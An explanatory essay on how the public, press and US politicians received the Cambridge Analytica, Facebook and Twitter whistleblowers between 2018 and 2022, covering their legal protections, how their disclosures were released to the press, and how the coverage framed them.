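# How the public, the press and politicians received technology whistleblowers before frontier AI: Cambridge Analytica, Facebook and Twitter

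## The three disclosures and what "reception" means

Between 2018 and 2022, whistleblowers from three technology companies took evidence to regulators, legislators and reporters, and each disclosure reached a mass audience. A whistleblower here is a present or former insider who tells an authority, the press or the public about what they believe is wrongdoing or danger. Christopher Wylie described how Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Frances Haugen copied Facebook's internal research. Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security, told federal agencies that the company had misled them about how poorly it protected its users. These three are the closest precedents for people who now leave or expose AI laboratories, which is one reason to study how Americans responded to them.

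### Cambridge Analytica: Christopher Wylie and Brittany Kaiser

In June 2013, Wylie, a Canadian living in Britain, became research director of SCL Group, a British military contractor that also worked on elections abroad. In his *Written Statement to the United States Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2018), Wylie said that SCL created Cambridge Analytica as its American brand, with money from the billionaire Robert Mercer, and that Mercer installed Steve Bannon, later Donald Trump's chief strategist, as vice president. The new firm had no staff of its own, so SCL's people did the work. In the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018), Wylie told British MPs that in July 2014 he informed the chief executive, Alexander Nix, that he did not want to continue, and that he scaled down his work until that autumn's midterm elections.

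His central allegation concerned a personality quiz. Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University academic, built a Facebook app, and his company paid people to take the quiz through it. They agreed to share their data for academic use, but the app also collected data on their Facebook friends, who had not consented. Roughly 320,000 people took the quiz, with at least 160 friends each on average, which makes a little over 50 million people. The Observer, the Guardian's Sunday sister paper, published the figure of more than 50 million, and two months later CBS News' *Christopher Wylie* gave it as up to 87 million. Cambridge Analytica used the data to build models of voters' personalities for political advertising. Facebook had learned of the harvesting by late 2015 and had not alerted the people affected, so the story was about Facebook from the start, even though Wylie had never worked there.

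Wylie had helped to run this project and he had the paperwork: a contract of 4 June 2014 between SCL and Kogan's company, invoices, bank records, and a letter in which Facebook's lawyers told him that Kogan's company had no authority to share or sell the data. Some of his other allegations rested on less direct knowledge. He told the senators that SCL or Cambridge Analytica had procured hacked material for clients, and that the firm had offered to discourage Black Americans from voting. For both he relied on internal documents he had seen and on what he had heard or understood, and he said he had taken no part. He also described contacts with Lukoil, a Russian oil company, while saying explicitly that he was not accusing anyone at the firm of knowingly colluding with Russian intelligence. (How well each claim survived later checking is a separate matter.)

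By his own account, Wylie reported to the British authorities months before the story was published. A formal dossier followed in March 2018 to the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, and the National Crime Agency. The FBI and the US Department of Justice later contacted him. The story came out on the weekend of Saturday 17 March 2018. Wylie posted his first tweet, "Here we go," that same weekend, according to the news site Heavy (2018).

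Brittany Kaiser was the second Cambridge Analytica insider to speak. She had been a director of business development there until early 2018, so she knew the years after Wylie left from the sales side. She spoke to the Guardian within a week of his story and gave evidence to the same committee of MPs on 17 April 2018. The firm's management had denied doing work for Leave.EU, a group campaigning for Britain to leave the European Union, but Kaiser said it had. She also thought other Facebook quizzes had probably pushed the number of people affected well above 87 million. In January 2020 she began publishing internal documents online.

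### Facebook: Frances Haugen

Haugen was a 37-year-old product manager with an engineering degree and a Harvard MBA who had previously worked at Google, Pinterest and Yelp. Her written testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Statement of Frances Haugen* (2021), says she joined Facebook in 2019 after someone close to her became radicalized online. She was lead product manager for civic misinformation and later worked on counter-espionage. Before she left in May 2021, she secretly copied a large part of what she could read on the company's internal systems. Most accounts say she copied tens of thousands of pages, but *How Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen became the company's worst nightmare* (Morris, 2021) gives a more cautious estimate of "thousands, perhaps tens of thousands".

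Haugen mainly alleged that Facebook's own research had found serious harms, and that its leaders hid the findings and put profit ahead of fixing them. CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint* made public filings that cite some of the evidence. In one internal study, 13.5% of teenage girls on Instagram, which Facebook owns, said that the app made thoughts of suicide and self-injury worse. Another document estimated that Facebook deleted under 5% of hate speech, and described that estimate as optimistic. A third described a programme called XCheck, which shielded high-profile users from most enforcement of the rules. Facebook replied that Haugen had mischaracterized the research. It said that on 11 of 12 measures of well-being, girls who were already struggling more often said that Instagram helped than that it hurt. Both sides were citing the same body of research, and they disagreed mainly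 about what it meant.

Her lawyers filed at least eight complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of financial markets, and gave redacted documents to Congress. Some also went to the attorneys general of five states, including Democratic California and Republican Tennessee. The Wall Street Journal began its series, the Facebook Files, in mid-September 2021 without naming its source. Haugen identified herself on the television programme 60 Minutes on 3 October. In late October, a group of news outlets published a second wave of reports, the Facebook Papers, based on the same documents.

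### Twitter: Peiter Zatko

Zatko was the most senior of the four. He was better known by his hacker name, Mudge, and had been a prominent figure in computer security since the 1990s. Twitter hired him as security lead in November 2020, a few months after teenage hackers took over some of the site's best-known accounts, and fired him in January 2022.

In July 2022 Zatko sent an 84-page complaint to the SEC, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, which handles consumer protection and privacy) and the Department of Justice. Lawmakers also received it, as CNN (2022) reported. He alleged that around half of Twitter's roughly 7,000 employees had broad access to its core systems and data, that executives had misled the board and regulators about this, and that the company was violating a 2011 settlement with the FTC. He also accused Twitter of knowingly employing agents of foreign governments. He had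 internal records as evidence, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's web page for his hearing, *Data Security at Risk* (2022), carries two disclosures with 46 exhibits in total.

The Washington Post and CNN published Zatko's allegations on 23 August 2022, as CJR's *Peiter Zatko, the Twitter whistleblower, goes to Washington* (2022) recounts. Twitter called the story a "false narrative" with "opportunistic timing". The timing was awkward because Elon Musk was trying to get out of a $44 billion agreement to buy the company, and he soon added the allegations to his legal case. Neither Wylie nor Haugen had a billionaire with such a direct financial stake in the public believing them.

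| | Cambridge Analytica | Facebook | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main insider | Christopher Wylie, research director | Frances Haugen, product manager | Peiter Zatko, security lead |
| Time in the company | June 2013 to late 2014 | 2019 to May 2021 | November 2020 to January 2022 |
| Documents | Contract, invoices, emails, legal letters | Thousands of pages, probably tens of thousands | 84-page complaint, 46 exhibits across two disclosures |
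| Authorities told | UK Information Commissioner, National Crime Agency | SEC, Congress, state attorneys general | SEC, FTC, Justice Department, Congress |
| Public learned | 17 March 2018 | Mid-September 2021; her name on 3 October | 23 August 2022 |
| US Senate testimony | 16 May 2018 | 5 October 2021 | 13 September 2022 |

### Why the SEC, and why not just a newspaper

The SEC polices what companies tell investors, so it seems an odd place to complain about teenagers' mental health. Haugen's lawyer, John Tye of the non-profit Whistleblower Aid, recalled in The Markup's *The Making of a Modern Whistleblower* (2021) that she hesitated because she did not want to be the company's adversary. He told her that filing would trigger legal protection against retaliation and that the SEC was one of the agencies most likely to bring a case.

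The lawyers recast each harm as a false statement to fit the SEC's remit. They argued that Facebook's public statements conflicted with its internal research, and that investors had a right to the truth. According to the legal site Just Security, all eight complaints it reviewed made this kind of argument. Whistleblower Aid also represented Zatko, and it again alleged misrepresentations to investors, along with breaches of the law that the FTC enforces.

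In return, the whistleblower gets a protected disclosure, a report made through a channel for which the law forbids retaliation. The SEC's *Whistleblower Protections* (2024) sets out the terms under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. An employer may not fire, demote, suspend or harass an employee for reporting what the employee reasonably believes is a breach of securities law. If it does, the employee can sue for reinstatement and double back pay. A separate rule forbids enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement to stop someone from contacting the SEC. A whistleblower whose information leads to a successful case can also collect 10% to 30% of what the SEC recovers.

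A newspaper offers none of this. The clearest ruling comes from a case about Boeing, which in 2007 fired two auditors for passing internal information to a Seattle reporter. They sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law that protects whistleblowers at publicly traded companies, and argued that a news story might eventually cause the information to reach Congress or a regulator. Judge Silverman (2011), in *Nicholas Tides, et al v. The Boeing Company*, rejected this for a federal appeals court. The relevant provision lists three kinds of recipient: federal agencies, Congress, and supervisors or others in the company with authority over misconduct. If a leak to a reporter counted because an official might one day read the article, he reasoned, then so would a disclosure to practically anybody. (Federal government employees are better off. Their statute covers "any disclosure", with exceptions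 for secrets, and courts have read it to include the press.)

Haugen therefore had strong legal protection for what she sent to the SEC and Congress, but much weaker protection for giving the same pages to the Wall Street Journal. Arbel (2021) reported in the Associated Press article *Could Facebook sue whistleblower Frances Haugen?* that courts had not tested whether Dodd-Frank protects leaks to the media. One whistleblower lawyer told Arbel that Facebook could sue over her nondisclosure agreement or over trade secrets; another argued that older rulings on nuclear and environmental whistleblowers should protect her. The quantity she took could also matter, since the National Law Review pointed out that protection depends partly on the scope of what a whistleblower removes. A Facebook executive had promised the Senate that the company would never retaliate against someone for speaking to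 Congress, but that promise did not cover speaking to the Journal.

According to the SEC, Dodd-Frank's protection is also limited to retaliation that comes after a written report to the agency. Twitter fired Zatko six months before his July 2022 complaint, so the complaint seems to have come too late to cover the firing, though it could cover any later retaliation.

Wylie was much more exposed. Soon after he left Cambridge Analytica, he was threatened with legal action by what he called a very aggressive team of lawyers, and he signed an undertaking of confidentiality. He told the MPs that if he broke it, he could be "sued into oblivion by Robert Mercer". He began helping the Guardian shortly after Trump's inauguration in January 2017, but remained an anonymous source for about a year while he and the journalists looked for a legal position that would let him come forward. He still faced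 the threat of a lawsuit when he put his name to the story. American law offered little assurance to someone in London, because the SEC says that Dodd-Frank does not specify whether its protection against retaliation applies overseas.

### Four parts of reception

A whistleblower's reception consists of four separate things: attention to the disclosure, belief in its claims, opinion of the person who made it, and support for action in response. These often go together, but they don't have to, so saying only that a whistleblower was "well received" is imprecise.

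Zatko's Senate hearing on 13 September 2022 drew plenty of attention, and senators of both parties treated his claims as serious. Charles Grassley, the committee's senior Republican, said that if the allegations were true, he did not see how Twitter's chief executive could keep his job. Yet the Democrat Amy Klobuchar complained that "we have not passed one bill out of the U.S. Senate" on competition, privacy or protecting children (NPR, carried by GPB, 2022). Both parties had been alarmed about technology companies for years, but no particular bill had enough support to pass.

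People can also believe a disclosure without thinking well of the person who made it. Minutes after Haugen testified, Facebook pointed out that she had worked there for less than two years, had no direct reports, and had repeatedly said that she did not work on the subject in question. Someone could think less of Haugen for those reasons and still believe the documents.

A reception is bipartisan when Democrats and Republicans respond about equally favourably, even if for different reasons, and polarized when belief or support differs sharply by party. Haugen's hearing looked bipartisan. Good Morning America (2021) reported that senators from both parties appeared to support her calls to regulate Facebook, though it was unclear how and when they would do so. Wylie's hearing looked less bipartisan. He told the senators that "Democracy is a bipartisan issue", but his evidence concerned a firm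 that Bannon had helped to lead and that had worked for Trump's campaign, which probably made it harder for Republicans to embrace. Carson, in *At US Senate hearing, Cambridge Analytica whistleblower takes center stage*, reported that Wylie's remarks were well received, "at least by the Democrats on hand". These are reporters' impressions of a few senators on a single day, and the public may have divided differently.

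## How the disclosures were released to the press

The way each whistleblower's evidence was published affected how much attention it received, though it is hard to say by how much. For example, newspapers had published most of the central allegation about Cambridge Analytica before Christopher Wylie was publicly known, and very little happened.

### The story before Wylie

On 11 December 2015 the Guardian ran an article by Harry Davies about Ted Cruz, the Republican senator then competing with Donald Trump for the presidential nomination. Cruz's campaign was using Cambridge Analytica. According to the SEC's complaint against Facebook (2019), the article reported that a researcher had obtained data from tens of millions of Facebook users and turned it into personality profiles for the firm to use in American elections. According to The Intercept, Davies also named the researcher as Aleksandr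 Kogan and wrote that he had collected the data largely without users' permission. These details were public 27 months before the scandal.

Davies had no named insider, and nobody involved would confirm the story. Kogan disputed the scale, putting it at "a couple of thousand responses" per client at most. Cruz's spokesperson said the data was legal and that users had given permission. Facebook said it was "carefully investigating". The story also appeared to be about Cruz. On the same day, *Ted Cruz's Secret Weapon* (Leswing, 2015) presented it to Fortune's readers as a story about a campaign's unusual source of information.

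The SEC alleged that a Facebook employee contacted Kogan and Cambridge Analytica the day the article appeared, and that within days both confirmed that Kogan had passed on personality scores derived from Facebook data. Facebook told them to delete the data. More than 30 employees, including senior managers, eventually learned of the breach, but the company did not tell the public.

In March 2017, The Intercept reported, citing five unnamed sources and an internal document, that Kogan's company had surveyed 185,000 people and extracted 30 million usable profiles from them and their friends. Trump was by then president, and the article noted that his campaign had paid Cambridge Analytica millions of dollars. A Facebook spokesperson replied that the company's investigation "has not uncovered anything that suggests wrongdoing", a statement the SEC later called false. This second report also drew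 little attention, which weakens the obvious explanation for the silence in 2015, that nobody yet had a reason to care about Trump's data consultants.

When shareholders sued Facebook for misleading them, the courts had to consider how much the public had known before 2018. In *Amalgamated Bank v. Facebook, Inc* (2023), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit took the shareholders' allegations as true, as courts do at that stage of a case. The majority concluded that the early articles had not conveyed the misconduct with enough "intensity and credibility" to correct Facebook's own statements, and stressed that Facebook had not confirmed anything. One of the three judges disagreed about how much was already public.

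### Wylie, Cadwalladr and three newsrooms

In February 2017 Carole Cadwalladr, a freelance features writer for the Observer, wrote about Robert Mercer's financial links to Cambridge Analytica. She then began using LinkedIn to contact people connected with the firm. According to Tobitt's *Observer's Carole Cadwalladr*, one of them told her to "find Chris Wylie", the man "who knows about the Facebook data". She and Wylie were soon talking on the phone for two hours a day. He was an anonymous source for an article that May, and legal letters followed at once.

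Because of his confidentiality undertaking, Wylie needed a strong public-interest case before he could speak under his own name. Cadwalladr told Tobitt (2018) that she spent months gathering other evidence to build one. Wylie also insisted that an American newspaper take part. He thought the story concerned "American votes, American data" and needed an American paper to tell it to Americans. Cadwalladr approached the New York Times in August 2017, but by her account it joined the Observer only three weeks before publication. She introduced Channel 4 News to Wylie in October, according to Press Gazette, and the broadcaster used her evidence to get legal clearance to film undercover at Cambridge Analytica.

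The partnership nearly broke down. BuzzFeed News reported that in February 2018 Cadwalladr's own lawyers threatened Channel 4 News with an injunction, without her editors' knowledge. She replied that she was protecting sources and holding everyone to an agreement to publish at the same time. The BBC's Panorama had also considered the Brexit part of the story but turned it down, saying it could not see all the evidence and did not have enough time. Cadwalladr said Wylie had decided to go to Panorama.

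The New York Times and the Guardian asked Facebook for comment on Monday 12 March. On Friday, Facebook sent the Observer a letter threatening to sue for defamation. At about 1.30 the next morning, London time, the company announced that it was suspending Cambridge Analytica for failing to delete the data. The newspapers came under pressure to publish early, and an Observer reporter stayed up all night rewriting the story around the announcement. The articles went online on Saturday 17 March. Two nights later, Channel 4 News showed Alexander Nix boasting that he could entrap politicians with sex workers.

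Facebook probably hoped to get ahead of the story. Its announcement also acknowledged that someone had misused its users' data, an acknowledgement Davies had lacked in 2015. Facebook's shares fell almost 7% on the Monday and nearly 18% within a week, a loss of more than $100 billion in market value.

Cadwalladr told Tobitt that the partnership gave the newsrooms "strength in numbers" and that she doubted the story would have been as big if the Observer had published alone. The partnership also had a legal benefit, because Facebook would have found an American newspaper much harder to sue. It sent its legal threat only to the Observer, which was exposed to Britain's stricter libel law. But unlike the 2015 article, the 2018 release had a named insider, his documents, undercover footage, several outlets and an admission from Facebook, so Cadwalladr could not have known which of these mattered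 most.

### Haugen: one newspaper, then television, then everyone

About ten months passed between Frances Haugen's first meeting with Jeff Horwitz, a Wall Street Journal reporter, and the last wave of her disclosures. *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen and WSJ Reporter Jeff Horwitz Reflect One Year On* (Hendrix, 2022) transcribes a public event where the two discussed the release. Horwitz had approached Haugen first, and she responded on the day Facebook dissolved Civic Integrity, the team she worked on. They met in early December 2020 on a hiking trail in Oakland, according to a New York Times column by Ben Smith that the Deccan Herald carried. "I auditioned Jeff for a while," she told Smith. She had read his reporting on Facebook in India, and she said she would not have talked to him if he had not already shown an interest in fragile countries.

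She copied much of the material in a rush. In spring 2021 she had moved to Puerto Rico, where Facebook's employment rules did not allow her to work, so she had about a month left at the company. Horwitz flew out to visit and stayed much longer than he had planned. Under the Journal's rules he could not tell her what to take, but he could ask questions, and he later admitted that he was pushing her. By his account, she expected Facebook to catch her "basically every morning". She left in May.

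The Journal had told Haugen it would start publishing within a month or six weeks, but it took four months. She did not fully decide to go public until August, after her lawyers told her it was delusional to think Facebook would not expose her. Facebook could see which files she had opened, and if it named her first, it could choose how to introduce her to the public.

The Facebook Files began on 13 September 2021 and ran to 11 major articles. Poynter noted that Haugen appeared on 60 Minutes on 3 October as the Journal published a profile of her. She testified to the Senate on 5 October. On 7 October, a communications firm working for her invited Horwitz and two of his editors to a video call with reporters from rival outlets. The group later grew to include 17 other American news organizations. Haugen offered them redacted copies of the documents on condition that they observe a shared publication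 date set by the group. One of the Journal's editors said, "This is a little awkward," and the Journal's team left before the call ended.

Haugen has given several reasons for sharing the documents with more outlets. She told the group that the Journal could have published more, especially about countries where English is not the main language. She had wanted an international group of outlets from the start, but in July her partner suffered a serious head injury and the planning stalled. The Journal had also declined to publish the documents in full, although she had given permission. Her press team warned her that outlets without access felt slighted and would "make you the story". Horwitz did not seem convinced by that argument.

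The reporters coordinated in a Slack channel they named "Apparently we're a consortium now". Their agreement lasted about two weeks. On Friday 22 October, the New York Times said it would run an article based on documents it had obtained before the group existed. NBC News then broke the embargo, and most of the others published on Monday the 25th. Nieman Lab cited a running list of 40 articles by group members that day, six of them from Politico. Haugen gave evidence to Parliament in London the same day.

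Other journalists criticized the arrangement. The Columbia Journalism Review called it "tremendously inefficient", because many newsrooms were writing similar stories from the same documents, and reported complaints that a small group was acting as gatekeeper. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of digital security, said the process had been "optimized for engagement over understanding". But the arrangement worked well as a way to get attention. One newspaper had months to understand difficult material in the first wave, and sharing the documents with other newsrooms in the second gave them a reason to cover the story instead of ignoring a rival's scoop.

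### Who ran Haugen's campaign, and who paid

Several people and organizations helped Haugen. Whistleblower Aid provided legal support. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, volunteered as another of her lawyers and in September brought in Bill Burton, a former aide to Barack Obama, whose firm handled public relations. As for money, Haugen told Smith that she had her own, partly because she "did buy crypto at the right time". Groups backed by Pierre Omidyar, the co-founder of eBay, began working with her in October, and she said she accepted their help only for travel and similar expenses. That leaves open who paid Burton's firm. (Her critics soon made use of both names.)

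Smith described the release as "polished", and many people thought it looked too good to be true, but Haugen told Horwitz that the process came "very close" to disaster. She said she had no idea how to compare whistleblower lawyers, and people around her disagreed about who should represent her. She thought Whistleblower Aid played a critical role for national security whistleblowers but was not necessarily a good fit for her. She had no media training until five days before she recorded 60 Minutes. The programme then published some of her SEC filings without her permission, which allowed others to write hasty versions of stories the Journal was still preparing.

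Burton arrived after the Journal had started reporting, so his firm cannot be the reason a major newspaper spent months on the documents, though it could well be why another 17 outlets joined in October.

### Zatko: regulators first, then two outlets at once

Whistleblower Aid also represented Peiter Zatko, and the release of his disclosures was much simpler. Weeks after he had complained to regulators and Congress, the Washington Post and CNN published his allegations on the same day. Both named him from the start, so Twitter had no chance to reveal his identity first. His lawyers may have been applying what they had learned from Haugen, but this is a guess. Zatko was also an easier client to present. He was already well known in his field, and his allegations about foreign agents were closer to the national security work that Haugen considered Whistleblower Aid's strength.

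Zatko testified to the Senate 21 days after the first articles about his disclosures, and Haugen 22 days after the first about hers. Wylie, who lived in London and had no Washington organization supporting him, waited 60 days for his Senate hearing, although British MPs heard him after 10.

### Sophie Zhang and the rival explanations

Sophie Zhang disclosed serious problems at Facebook a year before Haugen but never became famous. Facebook fired her in the autumn of 2020, after nearly three years as a data scientist there. On her last day she posted a 7,800-word memo to the company's internal forum, according to *Facebook whistleblower* (Ortutay, 2021), an Associated Press report. She described how governments in Azerbaijan, Honduras and elsewhere used fake accounts to influence their own citizens. She had also found coordinated political manipulation in India and Ecuador. BuzzFeed News published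 the memo's contents that September, according to *Facebook Whistleblower Sophie Zhang Shares Her Story* (Popovich, 2021). In April 2021 Zhang gave a fuller account to Julia Carrie Wong of the Guardian.

The Conversationalist (2021) called Zhang "virtually unknown" compared with Haugen, the "international media star". This comparison is an impression rather than a count of articles, but Wong shared it.

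| Release | Named insider | Where the main reported harm fell | Outlets at first publication | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian, 2015 | No | United States | One | Little |
| The Intercept, 2017 | No | United States | One | Little |
| Wylie, 2018 | Yes | United States and Britain | Three | Very large |
| Zhang, 2020–21 | Yes | Azerbaijan, Honduras, India, Ecuador | One each time | Little |
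| Haugen, 2021 | After 20 days | United States and many other countries | One, then 17 more | Very large |
| Zatko, 2022 | Yes | Twitter's users in general | Two | Large |

Whistleblowers and their lawyers tend to emphasize documents when explaining how a disclosure was received, and documents clearly helped Wylie and Haugen. They were not enough for Zhang. Soni (2021), in *A tale of two Facebook leaks*, noted that Zhang too gave Wong a trove of documents detailing the company's failures. Haugen's collection was probably broader, since she copied research from teams she had never worked on, and a broader collection can support more stories.

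The country affected looks like a more promising explanation for the difference in attention. Zhang's evidence mostly concerned people in other countries, to whom American editors and senators do not answer, while Wylie deliberately presented his story as an American one. Haugen's case is a better test, because the whistleblower, the documents and the publicists were the same for the American and foreign stories. She has said repeatedly that she came forward because of deaths in poorer countries where Facebook is effectively the internet, which is close to Zhang's subject. She told Horwitz that teenage mental health was simply the story that landed in the United States. If she is right, even a whistleblower as famous as Haugen could not get Americans equally interested in Ethiopia. But this is only one participant's impression, and the October articles did include substantial reporting on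 Ethiopia, India and the Arab world. An American subject does not guarantee attention either, as the Guardian's 2015 article and the Intercept's 2017 article showed.

The effects of country and topic are also difficult to separate. Readers, especially parents of teenagers, could more easily picture the harm from an app that made teenage girls feel worse than the harm from networks of fake accounts. A disclosure about American fake accounts, or about teenagers in Honduras, would help to separate the two effects, but these cases include neither.

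Timing may have hurt Zhang, whose memo came out during a pandemic and weeks before a presidential election. Haugen came forward after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, when many people were ready to believe that Facebook had let something terrible happen. But timing can explain almost any outcome in hindsight. Haugen's television interview aired on the day more than 600 journalists released the Pandora Papers, an investigation into offshore wealth, and if her story had received little attention, that coincidence would now seem the obvious reason.

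Wong put more weight on professional support. She told the Columbia Journalism Review that "the playing field was not level", and the magazine contrasted Zhang with Haugen, who had Burton as a publicist and Whistleblower Aid for legal help. Wong's explanation seems right for the autumn of 2021, when Haugen's team invited the group of outlets and the Guardian, which had published Zhang's account, was left out. It fits Wylie's case slightly less well, because he and a freelance journalist recruited his three outlets, apparently through persistence rather than a public relations budget. In the cases of Wylie, Haugen and Zatko, more than one large newsroom had its own access to the evidence, and therefore its own reason to keep covering the story, whereas Zhang's disclosures came out through one outlet at a time.

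The Conversationalist proposed another explanation, the whistleblower's identity, and objected to treating white, cisgender feminists as the default critics of technology. Comparing the two women cannot confirm or refute this explanation, because their cases also differed in subject, support and timing.

Six releases are too few to estimate how much each of at least six possible causes contributed, but a single counterexample can rule out a simple rule. Documents and a named insider do not guarantee attention, because Zhang had both. American victims do not guarantee it either. Starting with a single newspaper does not prevent a disclosure from getting attention, since Haugen started with one. Publicists or the use of several newsrooms may have made the difference, but neither explanation has been tested.

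The sample is also skewed toward whistleblowers who got press coverage, and comparing them more carefully cannot fix that. Zhang counts as the neglected whistleblower here, yet BuzzFeed News, the Guardian and the Associated Press all reported her findings. Insiders who approached a reporter but never got an article would make a much better comparison group, but almost nobody knows who they are.

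## What the news coverage emphasised

Editors had to choose which parts of each disclosure to emphasise. Haugen's documents could support articles about ethnic violence, drug cartels, exemptions for celebrities or teenagers' self-esteem, and Zatko's complaint could support articles about spies, careless engineering or spam. Researchers have measured these choices in detail only for Haugen. For Wylie and Zatko, the evidence is mostly the articles themselves and what other journalists wrote about the coverage.

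### Haugen first, then the harms

In *Plataformas en tela de juicio* (2024), Valderrama Barragán, a sociologist at the University of Warwick, studied how the press covered the Facebook Files and the Facebook Papers. He searched the news databases Nexis Uni, ProQuest and Gale for items from September to December 2021 that contained "Facebook Files", "Facebook Papers" or "Frances Haugen". The search returned 5,351 items, and removing duplicates, transcripts and other unsuitable material left 2,133.

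He then used a topic model, a program that sorts a large collection of texts by subject. It groups words that tend to occur in the same articles, so one group might include "metaverse" and "rebrand", and another "bill" and "law". It then estimates how much of each article belongs to each group. The program doesn't label the groups, so Valderrama Barragán worked out the subject of each from its most frequent words and most typical articles. He compared models with 20 to 45 topics and chose 25, because that kept the model simple and still separated one kind of harm from another.

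The most prominent topic was Haugen herself and her testimony to Congress. Facebook's change of name to Meta came second, and the most typical articles on it described the change as an attempt to distract from the scandal. Legislation, such as the European Union's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Bill, came third. Instagram's effect on the mental health of teenage girls was fourth, and was the highest-ranked topic about a harm. Misinformation and hate speech came next, in articles about Ethiopia, Myanmar and the attack on the US Capitol. Facebook's ranking algorithm and the XCheck programme followed.

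Haugen's first place should be read with caution because her name was one of the three search terms. The search was bound to find articles about her, and it would have missed an article about Instagram and teenagers that used none of the three terms. The model also split the harms across several topics, so it shows that Haugen was more prominent than any single harm, but not that she was more prominent than all of them combined. Valderrama Barragán claims more broadly that the press gave more weight to the whistleblower and the events around her than to the documents.

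The timing of the articles gives him some support. Their number peaked in early October, when Haugen appeared on television and testified, and the Facebook Papers produced only a second, lower peak. But Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp also went offline for most of Monday 4 October, the day between her interview and the hearing, according to CJR's *Whistleblower turns up the heat on Facebook and Instagram* (2021). Some of the articles Valderrama Barragán collected are about the outage.

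He describes these results as preliminary. English-language items made up 93% of the initial collection, partly because he searched for English labels, so his ranking mostly reflects the English-language press. An Ethiopian or Brazilian newspaper could have ranked the same harms differently.

A Wall Street Journal podcast episode introduced Haugen as "poised, incisive and intensely moral". Ben Smith, in the column carried by the Deccan Herald, called this "white-glove treatment of a treasured source", although Horwitz told him that after much reporting he agreed with the podcast's description of her. AllSides, a site that compares coverage by left-leaning and right-leaning outlets, found that outlets across the spectrum had covered her disclosures similarly, mostly as a sign of the damage that powerful technology companies do to society. The differences were minor, with some commentators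 on the left renewing calls to break up Facebook and some on the right focusing on her Democratic advisers and on whether her proposals would restrict political speech.

### How teenage girls became the main harm

Valderrama Barragán points out that most of the leaked documents were not about mental health. Haugen was originally concerned about elections, the design of the ranking algorithm and content moderation.

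The collection almost didn't include the mental health material. Haugen has written that Horwitz suggested the subject, and Horwitz's book, which Valderrama Barragán quotes, gives the same account. The two had talked about Instagram and teenagers, so she searched Facebook's internal network for half an hour and found little. She tried again that afternoon and found several documents, including a 2019 presentation with the line "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". Horwitz was amazed by the finding and by the fact that anyone at the company could have read it.

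Valderrama Barragán interviewed 20 people, including journalists who had worked on the leaked documents, activists, lawyers, politicians and former Meta employees. They broadly agreed that the emphasis on teenagers had drawn more public attention in the United States and Europe. Activists told him they had chosen this emphasis deliberately, to win support for regulation across the political spectrum, though they knew it left out other victims. One of them, whom he calls Cedric, said they had tried to put their energy into feasible reforms.

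Valderrama Barragán's term for this is "strategic causalism". Journalists, activists and other critics accepted that it is hard to prove that a platform causes a harm. They nevertheless promoted causal links between Facebook's products and particular harms, and they favoured the harms that seemed most likely to lead to regulation. The term isn't quite an accusation of dishonesty, since someone can sincerely believe in several harms and talk mainly about the one that persuades senators. The causal language also came from Facebook, whose researchers had written "we make" in a presentation that acknowledged how difficult it was to establish causation. (Whether the research could support such a claim is a question for later.)

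Some journalists were uneasy about this at the time. One reporter, called Alex in the study, told colleagues that a panel of about 20 teenagers was hardly a study and that the subject needed more research. When the colleagues asked whether Alex was taking Facebook's side, Alex replied that it was the side of the scientific method.

The interviews are good evidence that campaigners promoted the theme deliberately, but weaker evidence that their strategy explains its success. Those that Valderrama Barragán dates took place between October 2022 and June 2023, when the participants already knew which story had worked, and people tend to remember their successes as more planned than they were. The Journal had also published its article on Instagram and teenage girls on 14 September 2021, the second day of its series, while Haugen was still anonymous. The campaigners therefore seem to have amplified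 a theme that a reporter had proposed and the Journal had already made prominent.

Julia Carrie Wong, who had reported Sophie Zhang's disclosures for the Guardian, saw within weeks that teenage mental health appealed to politicians. She told Soni it was a "palatable, relatable, bipartisan issue" that American senators were happy to address. Wong said the Journal had also published a story about Facebook's failure to deal with human trafficking and violence around the world, but that story didn't get a congressional hearing. An activist from Latin America told Valderrama Barragán that campaigners had a more practical reason to focus on rich countries. Rules made in Chile or Colombia will not change how the platforms behave, the activist said, so campaigners have to persuade the places with large markets or company headquarters.

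*How the Media Frames Mental Health and Social Media* (Switzgable, 2022), an undergraduate thesis at the University of New Hampshire, is a much smaller study of how newspapers wrote about the theme. It analysed thirty printed articles, ten each from the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post. Switzgable searched for "Instagram" together with terms such as "mental health" and "teenagers", so the sample can show how reporters handled the subject but not how common it was.

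Most of the articles identified the company Facebook as the problem. Switzgable had expected to find articles that blamed technology itself or described teenagers as addicted to it, but found none that described addiction. Several articles repeated the figure of one in three without explaining what it meant for the girls over time. More than half discussed harm to girls, but only two gave figures for boys, although the leaked research reported that 14% of American boys said Instagram made them feel worse about themselves. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the subcommittee that heard Haugen, was a frequent source. The articles mostly treated regulation as something both parties could agree on.

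One student read thirty articles, so these are observations rather than measurements. The imbalance between girls and boys is the most useful observation because another reader could easily check it. It also fits the activists' statement to Valderrama Barragán that they had put the teenage girl in particular at the centre of the debate.

### The press's own critics

By the last week of October, the press was also commenting on the amount of coverage. The day after the main release, Poynter (2021) wrote "There's just so much" and quoted Joshua Benton of Nieman Lab, who joked that there were "5.37 gazillion new stories". Other writers objected to more than the quantity.

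In *The Awesome Hypocrisy of the "Facebook Papers" Moral Panic*, the journalist Matt Taibbi (2021) called the episode a moral panic, sociologists' term for public alarm that the media inflate by exaggerating a threat. He wrote that he had seldom seen a crisis so "openly stage-managed". By his account, Haugen gave the Journal her best material, then prolonged the outrage by giving the rest to other newsrooms on terms she set. He also accused those newsrooms of hypocrisy because, in his view, Facebook did what they did, only better.

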